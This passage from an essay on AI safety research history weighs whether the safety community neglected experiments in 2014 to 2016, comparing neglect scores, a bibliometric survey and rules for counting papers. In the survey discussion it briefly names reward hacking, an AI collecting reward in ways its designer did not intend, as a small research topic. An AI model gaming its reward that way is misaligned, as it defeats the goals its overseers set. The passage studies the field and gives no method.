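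Critch also gives an example where need and absolute size lead to different scores. Research on how people and robots interact gets a neglect score of 5 for 2015, although it was already an established area, because Critch wanted nearly all AI researchers to move into it. Critch would have given it 4 based on size alone.

A popular topic can even draw researchers away from related ones. Toner and Acharya raise the possibility that the prestige of adversarial examples led researchers to neglect other problems in robustness. If so, there could be thousands of experiments on adversarial examples and too few on the other problems, and counting them all as "robustness" would hide the shortage.

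A survey written at the end of the disputed period found something similar. In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched for papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of a sample of results were relevant. They found that interpretability was the largest source of growth, while reward hacking (collecting reward in ways the designer did not intend) and interruptibility remained small. They thought these two topics stayed small because they matter mainly in the long term, and that some work might also be missing because organisations chose not to publish it.

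Juric and colleagues found a large and mostly applied literature, not just papers about idealised agents. The most common keywords included "machine learning", on 3,052 articles, and "deep learning", on 1,910. Juric and colleagues still asked for more concrete empirical work, and for more simulated environments and benchmarks for testing systems.

Judging how much the field needed experiments also requires some idea of which experiments were possible. If Hubinger is right that the field had no suitable models to experiment on, it may have badly needed experiments in 2015, but nobody could have met much of that need.

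### Were they answering different questions?

The two sides may disagree because they are answering different questions. If the question is what a particular community chose to do, the motive rule is the right one, because only the work of worried people can show what worried people chose. If the question is what the world lacked, the usefulness rule is the right one, because an experiment that reduces the risk does so no matter who ran it or why.

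"They neglected experiments" and "there was no shortage of experiments" could both be true if the first describes a small community and the second describes the whole world. The community might have spent 2014 to 2016 almost entirely on theory while other people ran plenty of useful experiments. Both claims could also be false, if the community ran many experiments but the world still needed far more.

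This argument fits the dispute under Cotra's post quite well. The sceptic first claimed that theory dominated the field. That was a claim about the community, so the experimenters someone named in reply were the right kind of evidence against it. Dismissing their work as unhelpful may be fair criticism, but it doesn't make the work theoretical or show that the community chose not to do experiments. The sceptic had moved, without noticing, from what the community did to whether the work helped, and separating these questions would have avoided some of the argument.

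The argument does less well in other cases, where distinguishing the two questions would not have brought people any closer to agreement. Riedel and Steinhardt were both trying to decide which papers came from concern about advanced AI, and they still disagreed about Hendrycks's. Leech and Shlegeris were both estimating how much useful work outsiders had done, and they disagreed over a discount that neither could measure. Aaronson's complaint, that alignment had neither data nor clear mathematics, is about the quality of the theory.

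The questions also don't match the rules exactly. Finding out what the world lacked starts with a count by subject, which shows which experiments existed. Judging whether those experiments were enough requires the usefulness rule, and the disagreements over Critch's scores show that little agreement should be expected on that judgment. For finding out what the community chose, the motive rule is clearly better than the alternatives, but only without the "written anyway" test.

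The two-questions argument seems right about what the neglect claim means, but only partly right about why people disagree over it. Most versions of the claim are criticisms of a community, so citing many papers by people outside that community does not answer them.

### Should the community have used outside work?

A serious objection to keeping the questions apart is that people who believe a technology might kill everyone should want to use every relevant result, whoever produced it. The community should therefore have considered what research already existed when it chose its work. If outsiders were running good experiments, it was sensible to leave the experiments to them and work on theory, but only if the theorists knew about the experiments and built on them. A community that neither ran its own experiments nor used other people's would deserve criticism for both failures.

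This objection changes what one should count. The motive rule does not distinguish a theoretical paper that draws on fifty outside experiments from one that ignores them all.

The sample contains evidence on both sides. Christiano and colleagues built on earlier work with human ratings, and Leike and colleagues tested other people's algorithms. But the 2015 research priorities left adversarial examples off their list of problems more than a year after the first papers on the topic appeared, and "Concrete Problems" did the same after more than two years. These omissions don't show ignorance of the papers, which is unlikely in the case of "Concrete Problems" because Goodfellow and some of its authors worked at Google in those years.

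The exchange was probably poor in the other direction too. Juric and colleagues complained that a good deal of interesting safety research appeared only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments, which made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. An academic in 2018 who wanted to run an experiment on a problem from MIRI's agenda might not have known where to find the latest thinking on it, some of which was not public.

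One could test the objection directly by counting the outside experiments cited in papers by worried authors, separately for theoretical and empirical papers. Kirchner and colleagues already collected papers that their alignment preprints cited, so part of the data exists. If theoretical papers from 2014 to 2016 rarely cited an experiment by anyone, that would support the neglect claim better than any count of who ran the experiments. If they cited many, the claim would be much harder to defend, even if their authors never trained a model.
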